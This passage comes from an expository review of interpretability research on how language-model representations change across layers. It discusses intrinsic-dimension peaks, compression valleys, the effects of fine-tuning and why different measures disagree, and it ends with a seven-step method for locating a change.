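The evidence for the peak, its absence in shuffled text and its growth during training comes only from the dimension estimate. If Schulte and Rügamer are right that the true dimension of token data is zero, these findings describe distances between neighbours at a particular scale. They would still show that training changes the geometry, but not that a layer has gained independent directions.

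The link to model quality also depends on the estimate. Models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error (p = 0.01). For the height of the peak, the correlation was −0.46 (p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 points, one for each combination of model and text collection, but the points come from only five models and are not independent. Three of the points come from OPT, which has an unusually late peak.

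The probe results don't use the dimension estimate, and CKA is computed from inner products between inputs. Information imbalance is only partly independent of the estimate, because it relies on the same Euclidean neighbours as GRIDE. A reader who rejects the dimension estimates can therefore still accept that surface details fade as grammar and meaning become easier to read out, and that different models have similar middle layers. They would, however, have to give up the explanation that the models need more dimensions to represent abstract features.

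### A peak across texts and a valley within one text

Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gain was 2% to 16%, depending on the model. Picking the best of many layers could explain some of a 2% gain but could hardly explain a 16% gain.

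In Cheng and colleagues' study, by contrast, classification stayed about as good after the peak, possibly because a trained classifier can compensate when some directions are rescaled relative to others, while clustering and ranking use the distances between texts directly.

Skean and colleagues also found that matrix-based entropy, the spectral entropy discussed earlier, falls in Pythia's middle layers. The rows of their matrix represent all the tokens of a single text, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token of many texts, so the fall in entropy doesn't necessarily contradict the peak in dimension.

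A single token seems to cause most of the valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the representation of the marker at the beginning of a text grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its normal length in the middle layers. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose representations are equally long and at right angles to each other. Their entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If one representation becomes 1,000 times longer, it holds 99.99% of the total squared length and the entropy falls to about 0.002 bits, although the other 99 have not changed.

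They confirmed this in Llama-3-8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward component adds to the marker. The marker's representation then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the normalised entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Skean and colleagues had interpreted the valley as the model filtering out noise. The long marker is a simpler explanation for the low entropy, though it doesn't by itself explain why middle layers do well on the 32 tasks. An analysis of last tokens leaves the marker out of the matrix, so it can show a peak at the same depth as the valley.

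### Sentences that differ in one respect

Ordinary text varies in many ways at once, which makes it hard to know what raises the dimension. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. They ran six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on three such contrasts and estimated dimension at the last token with TwoNN. They used the peak dimension for ordinary text as a reference point.

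| Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex one had a higher dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clauses joined by "and" | The same clauses nested with "that" | From about the reference peak onwards |
| "The lawyers called the nurses that were waiting" | "The nurses that the lawyers called were waiting" | Mostly before the reference peak |
| A clause that fits only one noun | A clause that could describe either of two nouns | At most depths, by a small amount |

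The example sentences illustrate the type. The sentences in each pair end in the same word, so differences in the final word can't explain these results. After the reference peak, the difference in the second row disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because the simpler sentence ends inside a nested clause and the complex one does not.

The information imbalance results supported the special status of nesting. In five models, starting around the reference peak, the "and" sentences became worse at predicting the neighbours of the "that" sentences than the "that" sentences were at predicting theirs. The second contrast showed no such asymmetry. All the values were small, at most about 0.1, so the models represented the paired sentences very similarly throughout.

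They also removed one layer at a time, passing the previous layer's output straight to the next, and counted how often the predicted next token stayed the same. In four of six models, removing a layer within the reference peak changed the predictions for nested sentences especially often. In Qwen the effect came just after the peak, and in Gemma it was stronger for the "and" sentences. The other two contrasts showed no difference, so the causal evidence supports only the claim about nesting. Even for nesting, the test cannot show that the extra dimensions caused the changes, because removing a layer removes everything it does.

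### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can examine the same layer in two versions of a model on the same inputs. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, using 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They compared a model with no examples in the prompt, with five worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on similar questions.

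In Llama-3-8B, estimated dimension peaked near layer 16 of 32. The peak was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The overlap between each question's nearest neighbours in the original and fine-tuned models dropped from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In Llama-3-70B, the overlap dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of 80.

To see what had changed, Doimo and colleagues clustered the representations and compared the clusters with known categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. With five examples in the prompt, the clusters in Llama-3-8B's early layers matched the exam subjects with a score of 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. In the later layers, the clusters matched the answer letters with a score of about 0.25 after fine-tuning, but below 0.05 with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning and prompting with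 examples reached similar accuracy but changed different parts of the network.

Llama-2-7B showed no peak in dimension, but its clusters changed in the same two phases. A transition in the middle of the network can evidently happen without a visible peak.

Later studies place the largest change closer to the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared original models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. But the effective number of directions followed nearly the same curve in both versions.

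These studies used different training data, tokens and measures, so the locations they found do not contradict each other. Doimo and colleagues counted shared neighbours of the last token, which can change a lot even when inputs move only short distances. Zhao and colleagues averaged over tokens and used CKA, which mostly reflects the largest directions of variation.

The amount a layer changes is also a poor guide to its importance. When Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU changed by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to support a conclusion about any block. The difference was clearer in a training experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, where fine-tuning only one inner fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for fine-tuning all of them.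 The 37.5% result was the best of several settings, so the true advantage may be smaller.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested importance more directly in four models and six datasets. They ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the output, then checked the ranking by replacing the signals through the top 400 connections with signals from inputs with their key words masked. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but the amount of change in a layer was only weakly related to how much its connections mattered.

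### Why correct measures can disagree

Simple transformations show how such disagreements arise. The inputs in this table are the four corners of a square, except in the last column, where they fill the square densely. In the third row, the label is the exclusive-or of the two coordinates. In the fourth, it is the coordinate that the transformation preserves.

| What the layer does | Mutual information | Linear probe without a penalty | CKA with the previous layer | Estimated dimension |
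| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotates the points | No change | No change | 1 | No change |
| Stretches one axis threefold | No change | No change | 0.78 | Stays near 2 |
| Adds the product *xy* to (*x*, *y*) | No change | Rises from 0 bits to 1 | 0.94 | Stays near 2 |
| Deletes a coordinate irrelevant to the label | Falls from 2 bits to 1 for the input, no change for the label | No change for the label, falls to chance for the deleted coordinate | 0.71 | Falls from 2 to 1 |

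CKA shows a bigger change from stretching an axis than from adding the product, while a probe for exclusive-or shows the opposite. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different kinds of change.

The values also depend on details such as how much the deleted coordinate varied. If it had varied very little, CKA and the estimated dimension could both have missed the loss.

Another transformation helps explain the OLMo2 result. Suppose a layer keeps the same cloud of points but changes which input sits at which point. The distances between points stay the same, so the dimension and the effective number of directions don't change. But CKA compares the layers input by input, so it falls towards its null baseline if the reassignment is random. Fine-tuning can likewise rearrange inputs within a cloud while keeping its overall shape nearly the same.

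### Locating a change

A claim such as "the representation changes at layer 16" should include the kind of change, because another measure may show a change at a different layer. The following steps rule out the main alternative explanations.

1. Fix the inputs, the token position and the place in the layer where the recording happens. This prevents differences in the data or in the recording from looking like differences between layers. A second set of inputs then shows whether the result depends on the first. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest effect of fine-tuning at layer 22 using 150 prompts. Paraphrased prompts gave almost the same profile (a correlation of 0.99), and so did three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. Paraphrases test the wording but not the choice of topics. For that, the researcher needs different datasets,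 as in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), which found a shift between layers 8 and 14 of a Llama 2 model on every dataset.

2. Repeat the measurement on an untrained network with the same architecture. If the change appears there too, as it did with Alain and Bengio's probes, training did not cause it.

3. Add a shuffled baseline that suits the measure: shuffled rows for a similarity score, control labels for a probe and shuffled text for a dimension profile. This rules out results that chance, memorisation or word frequencies alone could produce.

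4. Vary the scale of the dimension estimate. Cheng and colleagues halved and doubled the number of neighbours and got nearly the same profiles, which rules out a peak that exists only at one arbitrary setting. Using more than one estimator is also worthwhile, as Joshi and colleagues did with TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE, although all three share the assumption of locally uniform density.

5. Resample the inputs to find out how uncertain the result is. Each resample should contain the same inputs at every layer, so that the researcher can calculate the difference between layers within it. For nearest-neighbour estimators, the inputs should be drawn without replacement, because a copy of an input lies at distance zero from the original and ruins the distance ratios. Related inputs, such as passages from one book, should stay together. This step rules out changes that are no larger than the sampling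 error.

6. Correct for having searched many layers. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but the problem remains. A simple remedy is to pick the layer using half of the inputs and measure the change there on the other half. This prevents a lucky fluctuation from inflating the size of the change. If several layers are nearly tied, the researcher should report the range, as Rahul and colleagues did.

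7. Intervene if the claim is about what the network uses. The intervention should target the feature that changed. An equally large random intervention, like Jiang's, rules out general damage, and the same intervention at other layers shows whether the effect is specific to this depth.

An intervention must also match the explanation it is meant to test, and removing a whole layer does not match the explanation for the dimension peak. Cheng and colleagues propose constraining the dimension of individual layers while the model processes language. If this harmed the model's handling of grammar and meaning more at the peak than elsewhere, it would support their interpretation much more directly than removing a layer would.
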